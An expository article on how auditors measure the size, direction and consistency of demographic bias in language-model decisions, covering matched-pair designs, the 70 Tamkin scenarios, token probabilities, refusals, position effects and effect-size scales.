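# Measuring the size, direction and consistency of demographic bias in AI decisions across scenarios

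## How an audit tests a model's decisions across scenarios

Organisations use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whom to interview, whose loan to approve or which patient to treat first. A system shows demographic bias if its answer depends on a person's race, gender, age or similar trait when that trait should make no difference. Researchers audit a system for bias by giving it the same case several times, changing only the person's stated or implied group, and comparing the answers. Most recent audits test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which read a case as ordinary text and can answer almost any question about it. One model may sort job applications in one firm and loan applications in another, so auditors often repeat the comparison over many kinds of decision. This gives them dozens of results per model, some in a group's favour, some against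 it and many with no clear difference. They then need statistics to measure the size, direction and consistency of the bias.

### From fictitious résumés to language models

The method comes from labour economics. Survey data show that Black Americans earn less than White Americans and are more often out of work, but employers see much about applicants that surveys don't record, so the data cannot establish whether employers discriminate. Some researchers instead sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but coaching could not make two actors identical, and the actors knew the study's purpose.

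Fictitious résumés avoid both problems. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. For most ads they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, résumé quality could not explain the difference.

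The method suits language models even better than employers. A personnel manager who received the same résumé under two names would notice, but an auditor can send a model each version in a separate request that contains nothing about the others. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that this lets an auditor measure bias in a single case, which is impossible with a human decision-maker. Audits of models can also be much larger. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of fourteen models on 24,024 matched pairs of candidates. The one model from 2023 favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, while the newer ones either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no clear difference.

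Audits match applications because comparing how a model treats the real applicants of each group can't separate bias from differences in qualifications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching posts in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants when only a 5 counted as success, but worse when a 4 also counted, though the estimates were imprecise. The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Across these versions, the eight models they tested generally rated women moderately above men and minority candidates moderately above White ones.

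An audit can easily end up comparing groups on different applications by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only in the name. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in any of the 36 comparisons they had planned. In a side experiment on the wording of the instructions, applications with Black-sounding names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but that subsample had paired the two groups of names with different sets of applications. On the applications both groups shared, the difference was only 0.01 points.

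### Seventy decisions and 9,450 prompts

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the method from one kind of decision to many. They had a language model propose topics and write a paragraph-long template for each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. They reviewed 96 templates and kept 70, covering decisions about loans, work visas, parole, organ transplants, refunds and backstage passes, among others. Each template ends in a yes-or-no question. The team meant "yes" to be the favourable answer to every question, so that a higher probability of "yes" would mean better treatment.

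Each of the 70 *scenarios* is one kind of decision, with everything fixed except the details that the audit varies. A *filling* is one version of a scenario with particular details inserted. For example, one filling of a hiring scenario describes a 30-year-old white woman, an accountant with glowing references and little experience, and ends with the question of whether the firm should offer her the job. Combining nine ages (20 to 100, in steps of ten), three genders and five races gives 135 fillings per scenario, for a total of 9,450 prompts (the texts that the model receives). A second version of the data uses names to signal race and gender instead of explicit labels.

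An audit also needs a *reference group* to compare other groups against. Tamkin and colleagues chose white 60-year-old men. They pooled the scenarios with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between scenarios. Compared with the reference group, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and people of other races, and to disfavour people over 60.

Those results describe a model from 2023, but researchers still reuse the scenarios. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) extends them to Dutch, with 151,200 prompts for the decision task. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran the scenarios on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Christian and Mazor planned to use them to test GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, but they inspected the prompts first and found enough problems that they rebuilt the set.

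Five of the 70 scenarios do not work as tests of bias. One is about blocking a telemarketer's future calls, and another is about permanently suspending an account. In both, the person the decision is about would want a "no", so a "yes" that appears to favour a group actually disfavours it. A third scenario gives the gender of a therapist but the race of the patient. The other two describe decisions that make little sense.

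A more widespread fault is that the language model used to fill in the blanks often changed other words too. For example, it described a 60-year-old military recruit as "young", "older" or "elderly", depending on race and gender. Of 1,890 sets of prompts that should have differed only in race, 1,729 (91%) also differed in something else. Christian and Mazor therefore wrote one fixed text per scenario and inserted only the group words, with matching grammar. They dropped age because a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher or a 100-year-old recruit is not believable. Their version has 520 prompts, one for each combination of 65 scenarios, two genders and four races. Anyone who uses the original set should at least reverse the sign of the result in the two scenarios where "no" is the better answer.

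### The shape of the data

The raw results of an audit form a long table with one row per request. Each row records the scenario, the filling, the group, the run number and the model's answer. The run number is included because many models answer the same text differently from one run to the next.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used all of these layers. They wrote six cases of acute pain and gave each patient one of eight identities (four races, two sexes). When they stated the identity outright, they ran every version five times, for 240 requests (6 × 8 × 5). When they implied it by a name, they used two names per identity, so that a quirk of one name would not be mistaken for an effect of the group, for another 480 requests. They then compared each identity with the White man on the same case and the same run. They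 also measured a *noise floor*, the difference that a statistic shows when identical inputs are run again, which in this study was how often two answers to the same prompt disagreed. A second study added 50 cases written by a clinician and widened the panel to 24 model configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons showed a difference that remained after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

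To summarise one scenario, the auditor starts from the *choice probability*, the probability that the model gives the answer favourable to the person, which can come from the model's output probabilities or from repeated answers. The average for one group over the fillings of a scenario is that group's *mean choice probability*. The *gap* is then

gap = mean choice probability of the group − mean choice probability of the reference group.

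If a model approves the loan with an average probability of 62% for the reference group and 59% for another group, the gap is −3 percentage points. A positive gap means the model favours the other group over the reference group. The order of subtraction differs between papers. Gao and colleagues subtract the rate for Black-sounding names from the rate for White-sounding names, so their +2.12 for the 2023 model becomes −2.12 when White applicants are the reference group.

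### What a gap measures

A gap is the effect of a group cue on one model's answers, in the scenarios and wording the auditor chose. This is narrower than "the effect of race". Bertrand and Mullainathan warned that some employers may not notice a name, and that people with distinctively Black names do not represent all Black Americans.

An audit's findings about a language model can depend on which cue signals a user's demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts that asked for advice on health, pay and the law, and signalled the same groups by first name, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit label. On legal questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered Black users more favourably than White users under some cues and less favourably under others.

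Changing a person's group in a text means changing words, and harmless rewording also changes models' answers. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender altered 14.9% of a model's answers to medical exam questions, while paraphrasing a single sentence altered 14.1%. They also compared 14 groups with the reference group on the 70 Tamkin scenarios. Llama 3.1's answers did not change significantly more for any of these groups than they did under a paraphrase of similar length. I would not take this as proof that the model treats the groups equally.

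 These tests register how much the answers change and ignore the direction, so a small but steady push against one group could slip through.

A gap does not predict what happens to real applicants, because real groups differ in the applications they send and a human may overrule the model. Bertrand and Mullainathan counted callbacks, so they could not measure the effect on jobs or pay. Tamkin and colleagues studied only the model's decisions, not the people who might act on them. Even a gap of zero does not rule out bias. Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from their applications and found that models could still infer race and gender from the rest, so a system could ignore every name and still penalise a group because of other details.

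### Standard error, interval, p-value and significance

Had Bertrand and Mullainathan repeated their experiment with new employers, they would not have got 3.20 points again. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. For a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ independent cases, it is

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

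With rates of 0.0965 and 0.0645 and 2,435 résumés per group, this comes to 0.0078, or 0.78 percentage points.

A *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 1.7 to 4.7 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The *p-value* is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. Here it is below 0.0001. By convention, researchers call a result *significant* when the p-value is below 0.05, or equivalently, when the 95% interval excludes zero.

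In the same experiment, sales employers called back 8.37% of the women's résumés with White-sounding names and 6.83% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of 1.54 points. With only about 500 résumés per group, the standard error is 1.65 points, the interval runs from −1.7 to 4.8 and the p-value is 0.35. The difference is not significant, but this doesn't show that sales employers treated the two groups alike, because the interval includes differences larger than the 3.20 points found overall.

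### Three invented models

Suppose an auditor tests three models, X, Y and Z, on the same ten scenarios and compares one group with one reference group. The figures below, which are invented, are gaps in percentage points.

| Scenario | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Approving a loan | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.15 |
| 2. Making a job offer | 4.6 | −5.4 | 0.25 |
| 3. Granting a work visa | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
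| 4. Accepting a tenant | 2.2 | −0.9 | 0.20 |
| 5. Paying an insurance claim | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 6. Awarding a scholarship | 0.2 | −4.8 | 0.22 |
| 7. Granting a building permit | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 8. Raising a credit limit | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 9. Granting parole | 4.1 | −1.0 | 0.20 |
| 10. Approving a refund | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| *Standard error of each gap* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| *Significant scenarios* | 3 | 3 | 10 |

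For Models X and Y, a gap is significant if it is more than 2.94 points (1.96 × 1.5) from zero. Model X has significant gaps on job offers, insurance claims and parole, all in the group's favour. Model Y has a significant gap in the group's favour on loans, and significant gaps against it on job offers and scholarships.

For Model Z the threshold is about 0.1 points, and all ten gaps are beyond it, although the largest is a quarter of a point. A standard error this small could reflect more data. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent fillings, so if the answers vary as much from filling to filling, a standard error one-thirtieth the size requires about 900 times as many fillings.

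X and Y each have three significant scenarios, and Z has ten. Which model is the most biased?

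## Mean choice probability and how it is obtained

Each gap in the table of invented models is one mean choice probability minus another. An auditor has to know which method produced these probabilities before ranking Models X, Y and Z, because the same model can look clearly biased under one method and nearly neutral under another.

For one scenario and one group with n fillings,

mean choice probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

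where pᵢ is the choice probability in filling i. To compare women with men in one of the Tamkin scenarios, the auditor averages 45 fillings for each gender, one for every combination of nine ages and five races.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it picks the next token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt stops exactly where the answer should begin, the auditor can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from a single request. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so Tamkin and colleagues rescaled the two:

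choice probability = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If p(yes) is 0.57 and p(no) is 0.38, the result is 0.60. It is also 0.60 if the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.04, but then the model would begin with something else, perhaps a refusal, nine times out of ten. The team therefore checked that the two probabilities added up to more than 0.99 on average.

*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can tell human writing from AI writing, used a more careful method. It added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer, averaged over both orders of the answer options, and excluded conditions in which the two answers together received less than 30% of the probability. For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, it closed the reasoning block while it was still empty, so that the next word had to be the answer. This makes the probability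 readable, but it tests the model in a mode that its users may never see.

The first token can also be a poor guide to the written answer, since a chat model may open with "Sure" or an apology. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the written answer on opinion-survey questions. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch.

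Newer models vary just as widely. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95–99% of items, while OLMo did so for as few as 58%. Part of OLMo's mismatch arises because a model writes a number one token at a time, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely number. On a different task, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that OLMo-7B's token probabilities closely matched its answers over 100 runs. An auditor can check the match for a particular model and prompt by sampling written answers for some of the fillings and comparing them with the probabilities.

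Token probabilities cannot be compared for many current models because the providers do not release them. OpenAI's interface rejects requests for them with the message that they "are not supported with reasoning models", according to a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting them with reasoning switched off, but not when also forcing the answer into a fixed format. A user of Google's models reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning mode is always on, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

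Once a model has written its reasoning, the token probability of "yes" is often close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already settled the answer. But an auditor wants the choice probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written, and the only practical way to estimate that is to have the model answer many times.

### Repeated answers

If k of n answers to the same prompt are "yes", the estimated choice probability is k/n, and its standard error is

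√( p(1 − p)/n ).

With 12 yeses in 20 answers, the estimate is 60% and the standard error is 11 percentage points. With 60 yeses in 100 answers, the standard error is still 4.9 points. Averaging over ten answers to each of 45 fillings reduces the standard error of a mean near 60% to 2.3 points.

Measuring small gaps this way therefore takes many answers. In the invented data, each gap for Models X and Y has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the choice probabilities are near 50%, that precision takes about 2,200 answers per group in every scenario. Model Z's standard error of 0.05 points would take about two million, so an error that small could realistically come only from token probabilities.

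The formula fails at the extremes. If all 20 answers are "no", it gives a standard error of zero, yet a model that approves 14% of the time would answer "no" all 20 times about 5% of the time.

Repeating a request is only useful if the model draws its answers at random, which the *temperature* setting controls. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the share of yeses estimates the choice probability. At 0, it picks the most probable token each time, so repeats add little. Auditors cannot always choose the temperature, because Anthropic rejects any non-default value for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

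Repeating the whole audit directly measures how much its results vary by chance. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave five families of models forced choices, such as which of two groups of people to save. They asked each comparison eight times, then reran every baseline. The choice rates changed by an average of 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the test set. A two-point gap in an audit of that size could easily be due to chance.

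### Refusals

Models sometimes decline to answer, and auditors often drop those responses before computing anything. This does no harm if refusals are equally common for all groups, but Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found uneven refusals in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, described as either American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 refused 20 of 60 prompts about Americans and 43 of 60 about North Koreans. The other two models refused none.

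Dropping these refusals could hide a difference between groups. Suppose the prompts had asked for approvals, and Llama had approved 24 of the 40 Americans and 10 of the 17 North Koreans it gave an answer on. The approval rates would be 60% and 59%. Out of all 60 requests per group, however, Llama would have approved 40% of the Americans and 17% of the North Koreans. Normalised token probabilities have the same problem, because dividing by p(yes) + p(no) removes whatever probability the model gives to a refusal.

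Refusals are easy to miscount. In a second set of prompts, which asked what action to take, Llama refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The original filter missed 20 of the refusals about North Koreans because the model had typed "can't" with a curly apostrophe. That mistake would have reduced the ratio of the two groups' refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

Models other than Llama also refuse unevenly. *VISTA* (2026) examined six models that describe photographs of people and found that two refused often. One of them, Qwen2-VL, refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the result for the remaining answers. If the application treats a refusal as a rejection, the auditor should also count it as a "no" in the mean choice probability.

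### Ratings

Some audits ask for a rating instead of a decision. To put a rating r on a scale from 0 to 1, the auditor computes

score = (r − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating),

so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75. If token probabilities are available, the auditor can first average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. This recovers small differences that a whole number conceals: a model that wavers between 3 and 4 for both groups, but leans to 4 a little more for one of them, may write "4" every time.

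A score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance of approval. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four open-weight models judge 210 résumés in several formats. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time.

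The same score also means different things in different models. The cutoff that best reproduced a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and DeepSeek's cutoff reproduced its decisions with a balanced accuracy of only 78%. A gap in scores therefore doesn't measure a gap in approvals, and a five-point gap in one model may not be equivalent to a five-point gap in another.

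Across the four models, ratings from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than ratings from 1 to 5, which did better than yes-or-no answers. Finer scales suit an auditor looking for small differences, as long as the report doesn't describe the ratings as decisions.

### Two candidates side by side

Auditors can also show a model two candidates and ask it to pick one. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) did this with 22 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, for 70 professions with ten job descriptions each. For every description, Rozado gave each model two résumés from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked it to choose the better candidate, then repeated the question with the names swapped. Of the 30,800 responses, 0.4% were invalid.

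The models picked the woman in 56.9% of cases and the man in 43.1%. Each of the 22 models favoured women significantly, and women were chosen more often in all 70 professions, though the difference was not significant for carpenters. Adding a line that stated the candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%.

The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models picked the first-listed candidate in 63.5% of cases, and 21 of the 22 leaned that way significantly. This is why an auditor must run both orders. Suppose that a model's preference for women adds g to the probability of picking the woman, and that being listed first adds b:

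woman listed first: 0.5 + g + b

woman listed second: 0.5 + g − b

The average of the two is 0.5 + g, because the position effect cancels, and half their difference is b. Rozado's figures give g = 0.069 and b = 0.135. If the effects add up, models would pick the woman 70% of the time in an audit that always listed her first, but 43% of the time in one that always listed her second. Anyone relying on the second audit would conclude that the models favour men.

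No standard correction can replace asking again with the order reversed, because the position effect differs between models. The four models that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the résumé listed second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first, and 58% more often when it came second. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five other models to rank four candidates and found an advantage for the first position. This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for their largest demographic effect, but the data were too noisy to establish that position mattered more.

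Averaging over both orders cannot reveal any preference a model may have between groups if the model always picks the first candidate, because each group then wins exactly half the time.

A share of picks also measures something different from a choice probability. When Rozado had the same models rate each résumé separately from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men, and no individual model showed a significant difference. A forced choice between two similar candidates turns a slight preference into a pick. Picking a woman also means rejecting a man, so if women get 56.9% of the picks, men get 43.1%, and the gap between the groups is 13.8 points.

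Allowing ties changes the result again. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested declared a tie every time the four applications were identical except for the names. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of how a model treats race or gender in particular.

### The probability level and the decision level

Many applications act only on the *top answer*, the one with the highest probability. An audit can therefore measure bias at the probability level, by comparing mean choice probabilities, or at the decision level, by counting top answers. One decision-level measure is the *flip rate*, the share of matched cases whose top answer changes when only the group changes.

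Bias can be larger in a model's decisions than in its probabilities, or smaller. Suppose a model choosing between a woman and a man gives 0.59 to the woman and 0.41 to the man in every filling. This is a moderate preference, but an application that takes the top answer picks the woman every time. Suppose another model approves loans with a probability of 0.90 for the reference group and 0.95 for another group. The gap is 5 points, but the top answer is "yes" for everyone, so the flip rate is zero. A smaller gap, from 0.49 to 0.51, would change every decision.

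This holds only if the application always takes the model's most probable answer. If it instead samples the answer at a temperature of 1, the loan applicants are approved 90% and 95% of the time, so the gap in decisions equals the gap in probabilities.

Decisions flip in cases that are already close to the threshold. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), closeness to the threshold was a fair predictor of which decisions changed with the person's group. Closeness alone is not a sign of bias, because many close cases are hard to decide. The flip rate depends on how many close cases the auditor happened to write, so the same model can have a high flip rate on one set of scenarios and a low one on another.

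### Six decision models on the Tamkin scenarios

*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) measured both levels on the same answers. It tested six *decision models*, which are language models built to sort, route or approve cases. These models return a probability for each option in one step, and the application acts on the most probable one. TypeSafe's Jev is closed. The other five are open: pplx-decider from Perplexity, clef-flash from Cloudflare, granite-switch from IBM, d1 from Liquid AI, and Kev by the developer Jared Palmer.

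Each model answered all 9,450 Tamkin prompts. For every combination of scenario, age and race, Havinga subtracted the man's log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), from the woman's, then averaged the differences within each of the 70 scenarios. Five of the six models favoured women, by 0.05 to 0.10, each with a corrected p-value below 0.001. The sixth, d1, also favoured women, by 0.018, but this was not significant. These differences are tiny in percentage points, at most 1.5 on average. Non-binary people had a similar or larger advantage over men, up to 0.21 in log-odds for pplx-decider.

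Gender was not always the strongest influence. In granite-switch, each additional decade of age lowered the log-odds of a favourable answer by 0.040, or about 0.32 between the ages of 20 and 100. Relative to white people, the log-odds for other races differed by between −0.012 and +0.196, and all but one of these differences were positive.

Swapping the man for a woman changed the top answer in 34 to 110 of 3,150 pairs (1% to 3.5%), depending on the model. In most models the changes mainly favoured women, but in pplx-decider they went both ways and in d1 they more often went against women. Jev's count should be adjusted down further because its answers vary between runs. When Havinga sent it the same 9,450 prompts again, 135 top answers changed, and noise at that rate would by itself change about 45 of the 3,150 pairs. The open models repeated their answers exactly.

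One weakness of these figures is that Havinga used the scenarios as published, which contain the stray differences in wording that Christian and Mazor found and include the two scenarios in which "no" is the better answer. The effects are small enough that the wording could account for some of them.

The makers of decision models advise acting only on confident answers. For k options, confidence is (k × highest probability − 1)/(k − 1), and TypeSafe's example threshold is 0.5. For a yes-or-no question, this threshold requires the top answer to have a probability of at least 0.75. Both answers passed in only one flipped pair, which came from clef-flash, so the threshold would stop nearly all outright reversals. It would not stop every difference in treatment, because a swap can move one answer across the threshold, so that one applicant is approved automatically and the matching applicant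 waits for a human reviewer.

The threshold worked less well on the ambiguous gender questions in BBQ, a test of stereotypes. These questions do not reveal which of two people fits a description, so the right answer is "unknown". The threshold removed many of the answers that named a person, but in granite-switch and pplx-decider, stereotyped answers passed more often than others. In granite-switch, the stereotyped share rose from 76% of the 347 answers that named a person to 85% of the 212 that passed. In pplx-decider, it rose from 81% of 43 to all 16 that passed. In d1, it fell slightly, from 72% to 67%.

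In another test, taking only the top answer magnified a model's lean. Havinga asked the models to guess a child's gender from a phrase with no clue to it. Clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named either one.

The question format also affected the results. Listing a seven-point scale from 7 to 1 instead of 1 to 7 shifted d1's average rating by 1.70 points, but Jev's by only 0.11. Reordering the answer options changed 30% of Kev's guesses about the children and none of clef-flash's.

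### Which readout suits which use

An audit of a particular application should obtain the model's decisions as the application does, as Havinga recommends, with the same model version and threshold. If the application approves applicants based on the model's top answer, the auditor should report approval rates and the flip rate. If it compares applicants with one another, the auditor should test paired choices in both orders. If it uses scores, the auditor should apply the application's cutoff and report who passes.

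Token probabilities are the best choice for comparing models in general, or for finding a bias too small to change many decisions, if they are available and agree with the written answers. With them, the auditor can detect in one request what would otherwise take thousands of sampled answers. Reasoning models can usually be measured only by repeating the question at the normal settings, and the auditor has to budget for enough answers.

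The same readout should be used for every model in a comparison. If the gaps for Model X came from paired choices and those for Model Z from token probabilities, X would look more biased even if the two models treated people identically.

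## Scales for the size of a gap: percentage points, log-odds and ratios

Suppose a model approves 7% of the reference group and 5% of another group in one scenario, and 95% of the reference group and 93% of the other group in a second. The gap is −2 percentage points in both scenarios. But the other group loses more than a quarter of the approvals it would get at the reference group's rate in the first scenario, and about one in fifty in the second. The table adds a third scenario with rates near 50% and compares all three on the usual scales.

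| Group against reference group | 5% against 7% | 49% against 51% | 93% against 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap in percentage points | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Log-odds difference | −0.36 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| Odds ratio | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| Cohen's *h* | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

### Percentage points

A gap in percentage points is the number of people per hundred who gain or lose the favourable answer because of their group. If a lender's approvals show a gap of −2 points, 200 of every 10,000 applicants from the group lose a loan because of their group. The gap has the same size whether the auditor counts approvals or rejections. The gap in a whole population is also the average of the gaps in its subgroups, weighted by their size, as *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and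 colleagues, 2023) explains for medical trials.

The drawback of percentage points is that the largest possible gap depends on the *base rate*, the reference group's mean choice probability. If the base rate is 95%, another group can be at most 5 points ahead but up to 95 points behind.

### Log-odds and odds ratios

The odds of a favourable answer are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.80 means odds of 4. The *odds ratio* is the group's odds divided by the reference group's, and the log-odds difference is its natural logarithm:

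log-odds difference = ln( p₁/(1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₀/(1 − p₀) ),

where p₁ is the group's probability and p₀ the reference group's. This scale suits the question of how strongly the group cue pushes the model's answer, because the same push is possible from any starting point. Tamkin and colleagues used it for their "discrimination score".

A given log-odds difference can mean very different things for applicants. To convert it back, the auditor multiplies the reference group's odds by e raised to the difference, then turns the new odds into a probability (odds/(1 + odds)). A difference of +1.0 multiplies the odds by 2.72. This moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, a gain of 23 points, but it moves 0.95 only to 0.98 and 0.05 only to 0.13. For small differences there is a shortcut:

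gap ≈ log-odds difference × p₀(1 − p₀).

A difference of 0.10 is therefore worth 2.5 points at a base rate of 50% and about half a point at 95%.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, had a Llama model write career plans for male and female students, once with a neutral prompt and once with one designed to make it stereotype. The model recommended an occupation that matched the gender stereotype in 35.1% of the neutral plans and 74.0% of the biased ones. The odds ratio is 5.26, and the paper concludes that such recommendations were "over five times more likely", but they were 2.1 times as likely. The two ratios are close only when both probabilities are small.

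The average difference in log-odds also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the conversion from probabilities, whereas the average difference in percentage points is the same either way. Colnet and colleagues give an invented example of a drug with an odds ratio of 0.17 among both women and men, but 0.26 in the two together. The same thing happens in an audit. Suppose the reference group has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 in two fillings, and the group cue adds 1.0 to the log-odds in each. The group's probabilities are then 0.23 and 0.96. The average log-odds difference is 1.0, but the mean choice probabilities are 0.50 and 0.60, and the log-odds difference between those is only 0.39. An auditor should therefore state whether the averaging came before or after the conversion to log-odds.

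### Ratios of selection rates

The *selection-rate ratio* is a group's approval rate divided by the reference group's, a natural comparison when few people succeed, as in hiring. US regulators use it in the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The scenario with rates of 5% and 7% has a ratio of 0.71, which is below that threshold, while the one with 93% and 95% has a ratio of 0.98, well above it.

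The ratio of rates depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or rejections. In the second scenario, the model rejects 7% of the group and 5% of the reference group, so the group's rejection rate is 40% higher. The scenario therefore looks almost fair when measured by approvals, but the worst of the three when measured by rejections. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) explains that the scale is compressed when nearly everyone has the outcome, because both rates are then close to 1 and so is their ratio, even if the effect is substantial. If the reference group's approval rate is 95%, the ratio of approval rates can't exceed about 1.05. Odds ratios avoid this problem, because counting rejections instead of approvals only inverts the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 1.43.

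### Cohen's h

The psychologist Jacob Cohen popularised a measure that stretches the ends of the scale less than log-odds do:

*h* = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀.

Cohen's *h* is useful for planning because its standard error is roughly √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) whatever the two rates are. Two gaps with the same *h* therefore take about the same number of independent answers to detect. Unlike log-odds, *h* is also defined when a probability is exactly 0 or 1. Its counterpart for ratings is Cohen's *d*.

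Cohen's *h* is less helpful for describing harm, since a difference between two angles means nothing to an applicant. Researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although Cohen advised using these labels only when nothing better was available. The gap between 50% and 60% has an *h* of about 0.2, and so does the gap between 5% and 10%, where the second group's chances are twice as good.

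### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of individual decisions that change when the person's apparent group changes. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested eleven models on cases from ten fields, including lending, hiring and criminal justice. Changing the name or another marker of identity flipped 2.2% of decisions on average. Control edits, which changed only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym, flipped more, about 5%.

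A large shift in probability can produce few flips, because only cases near the threshold flip. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) asked four models how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients. Person B was slightly less likely to benefit from treatment. The study then gave each model one more fact, for example that Person B was a primary caregiver and Person A had no dependents. A run counted as a flip if Person B's probability rose above 50%. On the caregiver fact, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift in the study but flipped in only 19% of runs, because Person B had started well below 50% in some versions of the case. GPT-5-mini shifted less on average but flipped in 81% of runs.

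A model can also lean consistently in one direction when its flip rate is near zero. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) scored the decision model Jev on BBQ's ambiguous questions by its top answers and by its probabilities. Jev's top answer was "unknown" 99.5% of the time, but the probability it gave to the other answers leaned towards the stereotype.

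A high flip rate can occur with a small gap. If six of 100 matched pairs flip in the group's favour and four flip against it, the flip rate is 10% but the approval rates differ by 2 percentage points.

### How the scale can change the result

An effect can be the same across groups on one scale and differ on another. Colnet and colleagues use data on a blood-pressure treatment that cut the five-year risk of stroke from 20% to 12% in patients at moderate risk, and from 1.5% to 0.9% in patients at mild risk. The treatment removes 40% of the risk in both groups, so the effect is identical as a ratio. In percentage points, the effect is more than ten times as large in the moderate-risk group (8 points, compared with 0.6).

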